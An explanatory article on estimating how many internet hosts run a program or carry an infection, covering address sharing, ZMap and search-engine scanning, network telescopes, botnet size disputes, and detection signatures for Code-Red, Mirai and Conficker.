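# Internet-wide scanning and network telescopes for measuring infected host populations

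## Hosts, addresses and the meanings of population size

Internet-wide scanning and network telescopes are two ways to estimate how many machines on the internet run a particular program or carry a particular infection. An active scan sends a probe to every address and records which ones reply, and how. A network telescope is a block of unused addresses whose operator records the traffic that arrives, much of it from infected machines looking for others to infect. Neither method needs access to the machines, but both record packets and addresses, and turning those into a number of machines takes several steps, starting with deciding which machines to count.

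### Addresses, ports and connections

A host is any machine connected to the internet, such as a laptop, server, home router or camera. An IP address is the number to which other machines send traffic. In version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4), an address is 32 bits long, so there are 2^32 = 4,294,967,296 addresses, some of them reserved for special purposes. Engineers name a block of addresses by the number of leading bits the addresses share. A /8 fixes the first 8 bits and leaves 24 free, so it holds 2^24, or about 16.8 million addresses, which is 1/256 of the whole space. A /16 holds 65,536 addresses and a /24 holds 256. IPv4 has few enough addresses for a scanner to try them all, but its successor, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses and has far too many to try.

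A port is a number from 0 to 65,535 that selects a service on a host. Web servers usually listen on port 80, and Telnet, an old protocol for remote login, uses port 23. Most services communicate over TCP, a protocol that opens every connection with three packets. The caller sends a SYN ("synchronise") packet to an address and port, a host that accepts the connection replies with a SYN-ACK, and the caller confirms with an ACK. If nothing listens on that port, the host normally sends back a refusal, though a firewall may discard the SYN without replying. Checking whether a service is listening therefore takes only a single SYN. Many infected machines send SYNs in large numbers to addresses about which they have no prior information.

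Many hosts do not keep a single address, and one that changes address daily can appear in a month's log under thirty different addresses. Internet providers commonly lend addresses to customers through the Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP) for a period called a lease, and may assign a different address afterwards. Lease policies vary widely. *Beyond Counting* (2016), which drew on four months of daily address activity, describes one block where the provider capped leases at 24 hours, so hosts changed address often, and another with leases so long that some addresses were active almost continuously. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) found that over 60% of hosts kept a single address for two months.

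Address sharing has the opposite effect. A home router uses network address translation (NAT), which gives each device in the house a private address and rewrites outgoing packets so they all appear to come from one public address. Many providers have run short of IPv4 addresses, so they add a second, much larger translator called a carrier-grade NAT. In *One IP address, many users*, an article for the network company Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed put the number of users behind one carrier-grade NAT address at hundreds or even thousands.

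Sharing on this scale is now normal. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, looked for addresses whose web traffic follows a smooth daily curve, because combining many users' traffic smooths out the jagged pattern of a single household. In the July 2025 logs of a large content delivery network, 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses passed this test, and they sent 41.1% of all IPv4 requests. The researchers then combined traffic from single-subscriber addresses until the total passed the same test, and estimated that each shared address generally served at least 50 to 100 subscribers. The 41.1% is a share of requests, and the share of hosts could differ, but a count that equates addresses with machines will clearly be inaccurate in many networks.

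NAT can also hide an infected host from a scan while leaving it visible to a telescope. Unless someone has set up forwarding, the translator drops a scanner's probe to a shared address because it has no record of which inside host should receive it. The infected host's outgoing probes pass through and arrive at a telescope bearing the shared address, though they may be indistinguishable from those of other hosts behind that address.

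### Worms, botnets and two ways of looking

A worm is a program that finds and infects further hosts without human help. A botnet is a set of infected hosts, called bots, that take orders from one controller, the botmaster. Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder (2011), in *Botnets*, a survey for the European Union's network security agency ENISA, define bots as infected machines that connect back to a central server or to other infected machines. The categories overlap because a botnet can use a worm to infect new hosts. Conficker, a malicious program that appeared in 2008, spread itself through a flaw in a network service and also contacted servers for instructions.

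How an infection spreads matters more for measurement than what it does afterwards. A worm that picks its targets at random sends probes everywhere, including to unused addresses. A bot that arrived as an e-mail attachment and contacts only its controller sends nothing to unused addresses, so a telescope will miss it. Defenders count such bots in other ways, often with a sinkhole, a server they run at an address that the bots contact for commands.

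An active scan detects only hosts that answer its probes. The scanner, usually a purpose-built tool such as ZMap, sends a SYN to one port at every IPv4 address. If an address accepts, the scanner may complete the connection and request identifying information from the service. The reply may show which program is running, sometimes which version, and occasionally that the host is infected, if the infection leaves a recognisable feature in the reply, called a signature. The scan describes each address only at the moment the probe arrived.

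A network telescope, also called a darknet, passively records traffic routed to a block of addresses that has no hosts. Since no one has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, the traffic comes mostly from scanning, misconfiguration and stray replies to forged packets. A worm that chooses IPv4 addresses uniformly at random will send on average one probe in 256 to a /8 telescope, so even a modest number of probes from an infected host is likely to reveal it. A /24 telescope receives only about one probe in 16.8 million, so many infected hosts will go undetected for a long time.

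### Choosing the quantity

"How many machines are affected?" can refer to at least six populations, and each suits a different decision.

| Quantity | What it includes | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hosts | Hosts that answer an unsolicited probe | How much of the internet can a scan see? |
| Exposed instances | Copies of a given program that answer such probes, compromised or not | How many copies have their owners left open to strangers? |
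| Vulnerable hosts | Hosts with a flaw that an attacker could exploit | How large could an outbreak become? |
| Hosts ever infected | All hosts infected at any time in a stated period | How many owners may have lost data? |
| Hosts still infected | Hosts infected now, whether online or switched off | How much clean-up remains? |
| Live population | Hosts infected and online at one moment | How much attack traffic could the botnet send now? |

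These groups only partly overlap. An exposed instance may already be patched. A vulnerable host behind a NAT may be out of reach of any scan but still be infected by a laptop that someone brings into the building. One host can also run several instances of the same program on different ports. When a new flaw becomes public, there may be no infected hosts but millions of vulnerable ones, and the number of vulnerable hosts should determine how urgently people patch.

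The three infected populations are the easiest to confuse, and simple arithmetic shows how far apart they can be without any error of measurement. Suppose that a botnet gains *a* new hosts a day, that an infection lasts *D* days on average, that an infected host is online for a fraction *f* of the time, that the botnet is neither growing nor shrinking, and that nobody catches it twice. Then

- hosts still infected at any moment = *aD*
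- live population = *faD*
- hosts ever infected during *T* days of watching = *aD* + *aT*

If a botnet gains 1,000 hosts a day, and each stays infected for 20 days and is online a quarter of the time, then 20,000 hosts are infected at any moment and 5,000 of them are online. A count of every host seen over 300 days will reach 320,000. All three figures are correct, but the last is 64 times the number online, and it would keep rising with longer observation even if the botnet stayed the same size. Any cumulative count therefore needs its period stated beside it.

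For an attack that tries to overwhelm a website with traffic, the relevant figure is the 5,000, multiplied by the bandwidth each bot can contribute. An internet provider planning to notify infected customers needs the 20,000, because a computer that is off tonight will still be infected when its owner turns it on. A bank whose customers' passwords the botnet has been stealing would want the 320,000, or its own customers' share of that number.

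### One set of botnets, several sizes

By 2007, published estimates of botnet size contradicted each other. Some researchers had reported botnets of 350,000 members, while others had reported botnets of a few hundred to a few thousand. *My Botnet Is Bigger Than Yours (Maybe, Better Than Yours)* (Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues, 2007) examined the conflict most fully, applying several counting methods to one collection of botnets.

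For 300 days, Rajab and colleagues captured malicious programs with honeypots, which are decoy machines for attackers to infect, and with simpler software that imitates vulnerable services. Of the 1,400 distinct programs they caught, 1,058 belonged to botnets run over Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text-chat system in which bots join a channel and wait for the botmaster's commands. They analysed each program in isolation to learn which server and channel it would join, then sent in a tracker that posed as a bot and logged the activity there. They gathered logs from 472 botnet channels.

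They distinguished two meanings of size. They defined a botnet's footprint as the overall infected population over its lifetime, and its live population as the number of bots present in the control channel at the same time. In practice they measured the footprint cumulatively, as the number of unique identities the tracker saw over the whole tracking period. Their definition of live population is slightly narrower than the one in the table above, since an infected host can be online but fail to reach the channel.

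Only 52% of the botnets broadcast their members' identities. Among those, the largest footprints exceeded 450,000 when the researchers counted user IDs, the names under which bots joined the channel, but were around 100,000 when they counted IP addresses. Live populations were normally a few thousand. The researchers saw 48,500 bots in one botnet over the entire tracking period, but never more than 3,000 at the same time. They attributed the difference to rapid turnover among the bots and the limited capacity of the chat servers.

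Totals across all the botnets were no more consistent, at 1,153,371 bots by user ID and 426,279 by IP address. Address sharing can raise the user ID count relative to the address count. So can a practice the group called cloning, in which a botmaster orders each bot to open further connections under new identities. Hosts that change address have the opposite effect, and in other botnets addresses have outnumbered identities. The group found cloning in 20 botnets with a combined footprint of nearly 130,000 bots. Those bots had created 2,383,500 clones, about 18 each, excluding clones made purely to flood a chat server. Botmasters also moved bots temporarily from one botnet to another, so a count taken just after a move included temporary members in the receiving botnet's total.

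Adding up the sizes of botnets counts some hosts twice if related botnets have hosts in common. To identify related botnets, Rajab and colleagues compared each pair on five features: the server's domain name or address, the name it gave itself, its software version, the channel name and the botmaster's ID. A shared domain name scored 1.5 points and every other match 0.5, and they treated a pair scoring 1.5 as related. They found 90 groups of related botnets, covering a quarter of those they tracked. Some matches could come from criminals reusing each other's software, but matching channel names and botmaster IDs are harder to explain that way.

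For botnets that hid their membership, the group turned to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses. A bot normally looks up its control server by name, and the DNS server keeps the answer for a while. The group probed 800,000 DNS servers for such stored answers and found traces of at least one botnet on 11% of them. The share of infected hosts cannot be worked out from this figure, because one stored answer might represent one infected machine or ten thousand. Many DNS servers also refuse such checks, so the method gives at best a lower bound on the botnets' footprint. The sinkhole behind the earlier figure of 350,000 recorded the addresses of bots that tried to connect, but those addresses could not show how many bots would have been on the real server at the same time.

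The paper concluded that the term "botnet size" was "currently poorly defined", and that anyone who states a size should also state the counting method. It also recommended combining several independent views of the same botnet, taken at the same time. This argument holds up better than the ratios, which reflect conditions peculiar to botnets run over IRC, where chat servers of limited capacity held down the live populations and cloning inflated the user IDs. By 2009, according to figures from the security company Symantec that Plohmann and colleagues cite, 69% of the centralised control servers it observed used the web protocol HTTP instead. There is therefore no basis for dividing a modern botnet's footprint by sixteen to get its live population.

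### The pull towards large numbers

Loose definitions let people who publish botnet sizes choose among several figures, and ENISA's experts thought they tend to choose high ones. In late 2010 the agency's project questioned botnet specialists on a mailing list, and Plohmann, Gerhards-Padilla and Leder (2011) published the results in *Botnets: 10 Tough Questions*. They wrote that media attention, publicity and interest in financial support are all tied to the reported level of threat, and that people had come to equate threat almost entirely with size. They saw in this "a significant incentive for overestimation". The figures that had drawn the most coverage were 7 to 9 million bots for Conficker, 13 million for Mariposa and 30 million for Bredolab.

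Giles Hogben, who edited ENISA's work on botnets, said in the agency's press release *Facing the cyber-zombies* that botnet numbers "define the political agenda" and determine hundreds of millions of euros of security spending.

The charge rests on the judgement of people in the field, who identified a motive and some very large numbers but did not show that any particular company had padded a count. An honest analyst can arrive at an inflated figure by counting addresses. Plohmann and colleagues give the example of Torpig, a botnet that researchers took over for ten days. Torpig assigned each bot its own identifier, and counting these gave around 180,000 bots. Counting IP addresses over the same ten days gave more than 1.2 million, nearly seven times as many. Counts can also be too low, since NAT hides hosts, and Plohmann and colleagues thought it hard to say how far any published size was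 off in either direction. So the incentive probably works mostly through selection, with companies publishing the largest of several defensible numbers because it makes the best headline.

Such disagreements continued after the ENISA study. The Flashback botnet infected Apple Macintosh computers in 2012, and Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* reported that counts for a single day ranged from half a million to a million. One security firm later announced that infections had fallen to tens of thousands, while another still found 700,000 bots contacting the botnet's servers.

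ENISA's experts advised readers to put little trust in a figure given without its method and time period, and cited two organisations that supplied both. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that tracks botnets, published three counts, which kept an address for 5, 10 or 30 days after its last sign of activity, so readers could see how much the total depended on that choice. The Conficker Working Group, which ran sinkholes for that botnet, presented its address count as an upper limit and said the true number of infections was 25% to 75% of that count. At the time, that meant 1 to 3 million hosts, well below the 7 to 9 million reported in headlines.

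## Scanning the whole address space

An active scan comes closest to measuring two of the six populations in the table above, reachable hosts and exposed instances. In 2010 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, needed three months and three machines to scan the internet for web servers that offer encrypted connections. In *ZMap*, Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) presented a free scanner that covers one port across all of IPv4 in under 45 minutes from a single ordinary server. In *Ten Years of ZMap*, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2024) counted 307 research papers based on ZMap data and traced 35% of internet-wide TCP scanning packets in early 2024 to the scanner.

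### How ZMap surveys IPv4

ZMap probes addresses in a scrambled order. If it went through them in numerical order, each network would receive its probes in one burst, and a brief outage could remove a whole block of addresses from the results. ZMap computes the order as it goes, because a shuffled list of every address would take up about 17 gigabytes.

The method uses the prime number *q* = 2^32 + 15 = 4,294,967,311, the smallest prime above 2^32. The numbers from 1 to *q* − 1 form what mathematicians call a cyclic group under multiplication modulo *q* (multiply, divide by *q*, keep the remainder). In such a group, certain numbers, called generators or primitive roots, produce every member of the group through repeated multiplication. ZMap picks a random generator *g* and a random starting number, then repeats

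next number = *g* × current number mod *q*

For example, with *q* = 7, *g* = 3 and a starting value of 1, the sequence runs 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then returns to 1, having visited every number from 1 to 6 exactly once. With the large prime, each number stands for an IPv4 address, apart from 15 that are too large. The sequence never reaches 0.0.0.0, which is reserved anyway. ZMap needs to store only the generator, the first address and the current address, and the scan is complete when the sequence returns to the first address. Choosing a new generator changes the order for the next scan. Recent versions use a larger group, with a prime just above 2^48, so that each number can encode both an address and a port.

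ZMap also keeps no list of the probes it has sent. One part of the program sends SYNs as fast as the network card allows, while another listens for replies. The listener must still separate real replies from stray traffic, and it does so with a check value hidden in each probe:

1. At the start of the scan, ZMap draws a secret key.
2. For each destination address, it uses the key to compute a short code that outsiders cannot predict.
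3. It writes the code into the SYN's source port and initial sequence number, two fields that the sender is free to choose.
4. A host that accepts the connection sends its SYN-ACK to that port and acknowledges that sequence number plus one, as TCP requires.
5. The listener recomputes the code from the address on the reply and discards any packet that does not match.

By default, ZMap sends only one probe to each address. After the last probe it listens for another eight seconds, because in a test on port 80 about 99.9% of replies arrived within that time. Some hosts repeat the same reply, occasionally tens of thousands of times, so the current version compares each reply with the last million and drops duplicates.

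A SYN-ACK shows only that something accepted a connection, and firewalls sometimes accept connections for addresses where no service is running. A companion program, ZGrab, therefore opens a new connection to each address that replied and sends a request suited to the service, such as one for a web server's home page. The identifying text it gets back is called a banner. In May 2013, 34.5 million addresses accepted a connection on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, but only 22.8 million completed the encryption handshake, so counting SYN-ACKs would have overstated the number of encrypted web servers by about half.

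The second step should also follow soon after the first, before addresses are reassigned to other hosts. For this reason, *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) finished both steps for IPv4 before starting on IPv6.

The packet rate is a simple division. About 3.7 billion IPv4 addresses lie outside the reserved blocks, and 45 minutes is 2,700 seconds, so a scan of one port needs

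3,700,000,000 / 2,700 ≈ 1.37 million packets per second

A gigabit Ethernet link can carry at most 1.488 million of the smallest packets per second, which is just fast enough to scan the whole IPv4 address space in 44 minutes. With ten times the bandwidth, a scan takes about four and a half minutes, according to the ZMap Project's *About the Project*. Because the scanner probes addresses in a scrambled order, a /24 receives only about one probe every ten seconds during a 44-minute scan.

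### Where the 98% coverage figure comes from

ZMap's designers estimated that one SYN probe per address finds 97.9% of the addresses where a service is listening, two find 98.8% and three find 99.4%. They had no complete list of services to check against, so they sent between 1 and 25 SYNs to every address in random 1% samples of IPv4, on port 443. The number of addresses that answered levelled off at about eight SYNs, and they treated that number as the true total.

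The plateau includes only addresses that answer probes from the University of Michigan, where the team ran the test. A network that blocks Michigan does not answer, even after 25 SYNs. Losses also appear to cluster. If each SYN had an independent 2.1% chance of getting lost, two SYNs would miss only 0.021 × 0.021, or 0.04%, of the addresses, but they missed 1.2%.

In *On the Origin of Scanning*, Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues (2020) tested the estimate by running synchronised scans from universities and research institutes in Australia, Brazil, Germany, Japan and the United States, from the scanning company Censys and, in one of three trials, from a commercial cloud provider. They counted a service as real if it completed an exchange with at least one of these scanners. By that standard, a single probe from one location found 96.3% of web servers. When one probe was lost, a second sent immediately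 after it was nearly always lost too. Scanning from two or three different networks raised coverage to 98–99%. Even the 96.3% figure is somewhat too high, because the total excludes servers that responded to none of the scanners.

### Censys and Shodan

One run of ZMap gives a snapshot of one port. Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected devices, scan continuously and keep a record of each service (a program listening on a particular port at a particular address). Many published counts of exposed software come from one of them, so their rules for adding and deleting records affect those counts.

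*Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sends about 26.5 million probes a second from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong. When a port accepts a connection, Censys tries to identify which of about 200 protocols the service uses, completes an exchange and works out details such as the manufacturer and software version. Statistical models use the results to predict where other services are. If a known service stops answering one site, the other sites try it over the next 24 hours, and Censys deletes the record if the service stays unresponsive for 72 hours. Censys deletes dead services faster than it finds new ones on unusual ports, so the company considers its total an underestimate.

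Shodan's *Crawler Algorithm* describes a simpler method, in which crawlers in many countries pick a random address and a random port from a list, record the banner, and start again. Read literally, this method could repeat an address before covering the rest, whereas ZMap never repeats an address within a scan. If crawlers picked targets independently and visited each one once a week on average, 37% (e^−1) of targets would go unvisited in any given week and 1.4% would go unvisited over 30 days. Shodan's *Data Timeframes* says that Shodan crawls the internet at least weekly, so the real crawlers may avoid repeats.

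| | Censys | Shodan |
|---|---|---|
| Ports | About 200 daily across IPv4, 300 daily in known cloud networks, all 65,536 about every nine months | Ports on Shodan's own list |
| Refresh of known services | At least daily | At least weekly |
| Removal of dead services | 72 hours after a check fails | Search shows the latest banner from the past 30 days |
| Records still live when tested in 2024 | 92% | 68% |

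The last row comes from the Censys team, who looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines and rescanned every service listed. ZoomEye, a Chinese engine, reported 3.5 billion services, but only about 10% of its records were still live. The team also set up 100 decoy servers and timed the first visits. Censys found them after 12 hours on average and Shodan after 76. Censys was testing its own competitors, but the engines' ranking by accuracy exactly matched their ranking by the age of their records, which makes bias in the test a less likely explanation for the results.

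To measure Censys's coverage, the team used ZMap to probe a random 0.1% of all combinations of IPv4 address and port. Censys had records for 98% of the services in this sample on the ten most popular ports and 97% on the top hundred, but only 62% across all ports. These percentages cover only services that a scan can detect, because the sample was itself collected by scanning.

### What a scan misses

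A lost packet makes a working service look like an empty address, so in repeated scans from one place the service seems to disappear and return. Wan and colleagues found this pattern in just over half of the services their tests missed. Slower scanning does not seem to help, since ZMap's designers found no relation between speed and the share of addresses that answered at rates from 1,000 to 1.4 million packets per second. The contents of the probe matter more than its speed. The original ZMap sent the smallest possible SYN, and *Ten Years of ZMap* reports that adding any of several optional TCP fields, which ordinary computers include, raised the number of replies on port 80 by 1.5–2%.

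Blocking is steadier and usually affects whole networks, which ignore one scanner in every trial while answering others. Censys scans constantly from known addresses, and it could not reach about 5% of web servers in any of the three trials in 2019. Three hosting companies accounted for two-thirds of these servers. Because so few companies decide what to block, one scanner can miss a large part of a country. Censys missed 43% of the web servers in Bangladesh and 27% of those in South Africa. It has since changed and expanded the addresses it scans from. Some blocks are automatic. Ruhr University Bochum answered every scanner for the first two hours of one scan, and after that answered only the one that spread its probes over 64 source addresses.

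A scanner's location can affect which servers it reaches, even when nobody is blocking scanners as such. About 1.1% of Japanese web servers and 2% of Australian ones answered only from inside the country, and more than 100 American networks, mostly small financial, healthcare and utility companies, were unreachable from Brazil. This hardly affects a worldwide total, but it can distort a comparison between countries or industries. Coverage also depends on the protocol. Scans for SSH, the usual protocol for secure remote login, missed 8–18% of servers, partly because SSH software drops some connections at random when it has many unfinished logins. An immediate retry reaches many of these servers.

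Services on unusual ports can cause a much larger undercount. *Ten Years of ZMap* cites a study that found only 3% of web services using HTTP on port 80, and only 6% of services using TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, on port 443. A scan of a program's default port counts only the copies whose owners left the default setting unchanged. If the count keeps rising as the scanner adds ports, that suggests more copies remain uncounted.

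Further scanning cannot show how many hosts are hidden behind firewalls and NATs, because an address that drops every probe looks the same as an unused address, regardless of where or when the scan is run. Estimating the number of hidden hosts requires other evidence, such as the traffic they send out.

### Records of things that are not there

Stale records inflate a count. Suppose that 10,000 hosts run some program and each changes address every 10 days. A database that records every new address immediately and keeps stale records for 30 days will hold one live record and three stale ones for each host, or 40,000 records. With a three-day limit, it would hold 13,000. A quick rescan of a random sample of records reveals the problem, because the stale ones will not answer.

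Decoys add records much faster because they accept connections on nearly every port and return almost the same reply on each. A single decoy can add as many records as 65,000 ordinary servers. The Censys team removed any host that answered on more than 20 ports in this way. Only 0.2% of hosts met that description, but their records outnumbered genuine services in the raw data. By a rough calculation, decoys produced around 70% of the apparent services. The 0.1% sample contained 4.1 million apparent services before filtering, or about 4.1 billion for the whole internet. Censys holds about 730 million live records and estimates that it sees 62% of services, which implies a true total near 1.2 billion.

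Scans can also mislabel real services. Shodan listed 216,000 devices running CODESYS, an industrial control program, but the Censys team could confirm only 2,600. Shodan had applied the label when a reply on one port contained the words "operating" and "system", which matched many ordinary web servers. Scans misidentify infected hosts in much the same way.

### Estimating a total from a random sample

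A survey that needs only a total can probe a random sample of addresses instead of all of them. With ZMap, this means stopping the scrambled sequence early. If *x* of *n* sampled addresses answer, the hit rate is *h* = *x*/*n*, and the 95% confidence interval is approximately

*h* ± 1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*)

The 2013 ZMap paper probed 2.15 million random addresses on each of more than 9,000 ports. On port 80, 1.77% of them, or about 38,000 addresses, accepted connections. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0177 × 0.9823 / 2,150,000) = 0.00018, or 0.018 percentage points, which gives an interval of 1.752% to 1.788%. Multiplying by 3.7 billion public addresses gives an estimate of 65.5 million, plus or minus about 650,000. This estimate required less than 0.1% of the probes in a full scan.

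A full scan of port 443 in May 2013 provides a check on the sample's estimate. The sample's hit rate of 0.93% scales up to 34.4 million addresses, with a margin of about half a million, and the full scan counted 34.5 million.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the scan also misses 3.7% of services, as Wan and colleagues estimated for a single probe, the true figure for port 80 is nearer 68 million, well outside the interval. The hit rate also changes with the time of day. ZMap's designers scanned repeatedly for 24 hours and found that it varied by 3.1% in either direction, which on port 80 would be 2 million addresses. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error of 650,000 but neither of the other two errors.

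Rarer infections need larger samples to measure precisely. When few addresses answer, the margin as a share of the estimate is about 1.96/√*x*, where *x* is the number of hits, so precision depends almost entirely on *x*. Suppose an infection is detectable at one address in 100,000, or 37,000 addresses in all. A sample of 2.15 million will find about 21 of them, for a margin of 42%. Reducing the margin to 10% takes about 384 hits and therefore 38 million probes, 1% of the public address space. A sample with no hits does not prove that the infection is absent. The 95% upper limit on the affected share is then about 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of probes, which for 2.15 million probes still allows around 5,200 affected addresses.

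These formulas assume that the scanner draws each address separately. Neighbouring addresses are often used by one company for the same equipment, so a sample of whole /24s contains less information than the same number of addresses drawn separately, and the formulas will give intervals that are too narrow.

### IPv6

The 128-bit address space of IPv6 is too large to scan in full or sample at random. A single local network typically has a /64 block, which contains 2^64 addresses. ZMap, sending 1.37 million packets per second, would need more than 400,000 years to try them all. Random sampling fails because almost every address drawn would be unused. This gap in coverage is no longer minor. *IPv6 Hitlist Service* (Gasser, Sattler and colleagues, 2026) notes that in March 2026 Google received more user traffic over IPv6 than over IPv4 for the first time.

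IPv6 scanners rely on hitlists, which are lists of previously seen addresses. Gasser and colleagues run a service that collects them from sources such as DNS records and traceroutes, which reveal the routers along a path. By May 2026 it had gathered 5.24 billion addresses. The team removed 81 million because their owners had opted out or no network currently routed them. It then looked for blocks in which every address answers, the IPv6 counterpart of a decoy. The team probes 16 random addresses spread evenly across a block and, if all 16 answer, treats the whole block as responding, because 16 random addresses would almost never all be in use. This removed another 678 million. Dropping addresses that had been silent for over 30 days removed 4.02 billion more and left 458 million to scan.

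The team checked the list's coverage by comparing it with three months of IPv6 traffic at a large central European provider. The full collection included at least one address in 87.1% of the networks that sent traffic, and in 56.5% of the /48 blocks, a common size for one customer site. Only 8.8% of those blocks contained an address that answered probes. Many of the blocks appeared in the traffic for only a day or two, probably because providers keep moving customers to new ones, and a list of past addresses will always lag behind these changes. Hitlists are therefore much better for finding servers and routers than home devices. They are also not random samples, so a percentage calculated from one cannot be extrapolated to all IPv6 hosts.

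Other approaches extend the lists without removing this limitation. Some programs use patterns in known addresses to guess new ones. *Cleaning the NTP Pool* (2026) describes passive collection, in which researchers run public time servers and record the addresses of devices that query them. *XMap* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner that varies only a chosen stretch of the address. Varying bits 33 to 64 takes as many probes as one IPv4 scan and tries one address in every /64 of a provider's block, which is a quick way to find the routers at the edge of customers' networks.

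### Rules of conduct

Researchers can't ask every owner's permission before a scan, so they follow voluntary rules. ZMap's designers published a set in 2013 and revised it in *Ten Years of ZMap*. They advise researchers to check first whether an existing dataset will do, and otherwise to scan no more often and no faster than the research needs. The scanning addresses should lead to a web page that explains the project and gives a contact, and owners should have a simple way to opt out. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025), a survey of cryptocurrency networks, followed this practice and kept to 50,000 packets per second. At that rate, scanning one port across the address space takes about 20 hours.

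The rules also call for testing new probes on one's own equipment first. Censys once sent a probe that fully complied with the protocol but triggered a bug in some Juniper routers, and stopped the scan until Juniper had a fix. Researchers should never exploit a flaw or get past a login. In 2012, an anonymous group used default passwords to take over thousands of devices and scan the internet from them.

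Opt-outs reduce coverage only slightly. After running about 200 scans over a year, the ZMap team had excluded 91 organisations and individuals, who held 0.11% of public IPv4 addresses.

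## Recognising an infected machine

A scan can show that a host runs a web server, and a telescope can show that a host sent a packet to an unused address, but neither proves infection. Most hosts that answer on a port are healthy, and infection can stop a host from answering. Antonakakis, April and colleagues report in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* that Mirai, a worm that took over cameras, video recorders and home routers in 2016, shut down common services on each device, so scanners often got no reply. Many uninfected hosts also send packets to unused addresses. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in *Code-Red* that before the Code-Red worm appeared in July 2001, 100 to 600 hosts were sending unsolicited SYNs to one /8 telescope in any two-hour period.

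To count infected hosts, an analyst needs a signature that matches most of them and very few others.

### Two error rates

A signature's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of infected hosts that it matches. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of uninfected hosts that it matches. If *M* hosts respond to a scan and *N* of them are infected, the expected number of matches is

matches = *sN* + *f*(*M* − *N*)

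Suppose 100 million hosts respond to a scan, 10,000 of them are infected, and the signature has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The scan will flag 9,500 infected hosts and 99,990 healthy ones. The total of 109,490 is about eleven times the real infected population, and fewer than 9% of the flagged hosts are infected.

In principle, an analyst can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

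*N* = (matches − *fM*) / (*s* − *f*)

The correction works only if the analyst knows *f* very precisely. In the example, an analyst who took *f* to be 0.08% would estimate 31,000 infected hosts, and one who took it to be 0.12% would get a negative number. To keep false matches below a tenth of the true ones, *f* would have to be about 1 in 100,000 or lower. When an infection is rare, missing infected hosts distorts the estimate much less than falsely matching healthy ones. A signature that missed half of the infected hosts but never matched a healthy one would give an estimate of 5,000, half the true number.

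The best way to measure the false-positive rate *f* is to test the signature where there can be no infection, such as on new devices or on traffic recorded before the outbreak. By the 3/*n* rule for samples with no hits, showing that *f* is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean hosts without a single match.

### Code-Red's 23 addresses

Code-Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Each infected host ran 100 probing routines at once. Each routine chose its targets using a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The first version of the worm used fixed seeds, so every infected host probed the same addresses in the same order.

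Moore and colleagues noticed that the seemingly infected hosts were all probing the same 23 addresses in their /8. To check this, they obtained a disassembled copy of the worm from the security company eEye, reimplemented its number generator and computed the first thousand targets of each routine. The calculation produced the same 23 addresses. All 23 were among the first 59 targets of their routines, so a newly infected host would probe them all within 15 minutes. Another program might reach all 23 by sweeping the whole block, but it would also probe millions of other addresses there.

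The fixed list also gave a clue to the worm's origin. The first three hosts that probed the telescope were not on any routine's list, so no infected host would have found them. The researchers believed whoever released the worm had broken into those three machines and launched it from them.

On 19 July a new version began to spread, identical except that each host started from a random seed. This version caused the large outbreak, and the 23-address test could not detect it.

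### Mirai's sequence number

Mirai's signature is harder to remove because the worm uses it to find victims. Like ZMap, Mirai keeps no list of its probes and recognises real replies by a value it puts in each SYN. Mirai copies the destination address into the initial sequence number, which is normally a random 32-bit number, whereas ZMap uses a secret code.

Researchers at Merit Network, which runs a large telescope in Michigan, found the pattern by reading Mirai's source code after its author posted it on a hacker forum in September 2016. They could then search their old recordings, where the first Mirai scan dated from 1 August (Merit, 2017).

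This signature has unusually strong evidence of a low false-positive rate. A random sequence number has a 1 in 2^32 chance of equalling the destination address, so Antonakakis and colleagues expected about 86 accidental matches in the 370 billion packets they had from seven months at the Merit telescope, but they found 116.2 billion. They also checked traffic from before the outbreak, in which only three addresses had sent matching packets. Two of those had sent five packets between them, and the third belonged to Team Cymru, a security company that regularly scans port 443.

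However, the signature identifies a whole family of programs. Once the code was public, other criminals built their own versions, and Antonakakis and colleagues traced 33 separate clusters of control infrastructure. Some variants kept the signature but attacked new targets. In *Revisiting Mirai*, a thesis on traffic at a telescope in Delft, Ali (2024) found that 22% of packets with the signature went to port 52869, which a variant called Satori attacks.

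Malware developers removed the signature from several other variants. To look for these variants, Ali examined addresses that alternated between sending packets with the signature and packets without it. Mirai does not survive a reboot, so a vulnerable device may lose one infection and then catch another from a variant that lacks the signature. Two infected devices behind the same NAT would produce a similar mixture. Ali had no independent record of which devices were infected, so these addresses are only possible cases.

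The share of Mirai-family infections that the Mirai signature detects is unknown, and a falling count could mean that operators have switched to variants without it. The false-positive rate could also rise, because anyone can write the destination address into the sequence number.

### Conficker's error code

Conficker's signature appeared in replies, so an active scan could detect it. Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, explained how:

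1. Windows has a function that other machines can call over port 445 to simplify a file path. It turns `aaa\bbb\..\ccc` into `aaa\ccc`. Conficker used a bug in this function to get in.
2. Once installed, Conficker intercepts calls to the function and rejects any path that contains `\..\` or is longer than 200 characters. This blocks other malware that uses the same bug.
3. For each rejected path, the caller receives error code 87, which means "invalid parameter".
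4. A scanner sends a harmless path that contains `\..\`. A clean machine simplifies it and returns 0, while an infected one returns 87.

The test for Conficker worked on all three variants known at the time. It also worked on machines with Microsoft's patch installed, some of which Conficker had infected through USB sticks or shared folders. According to eWeek's *Security Researchers Score Win Against Conficker Worm*, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky wrote that the change Conficker made was detectable "remotely, anonymously and very, very quickly".

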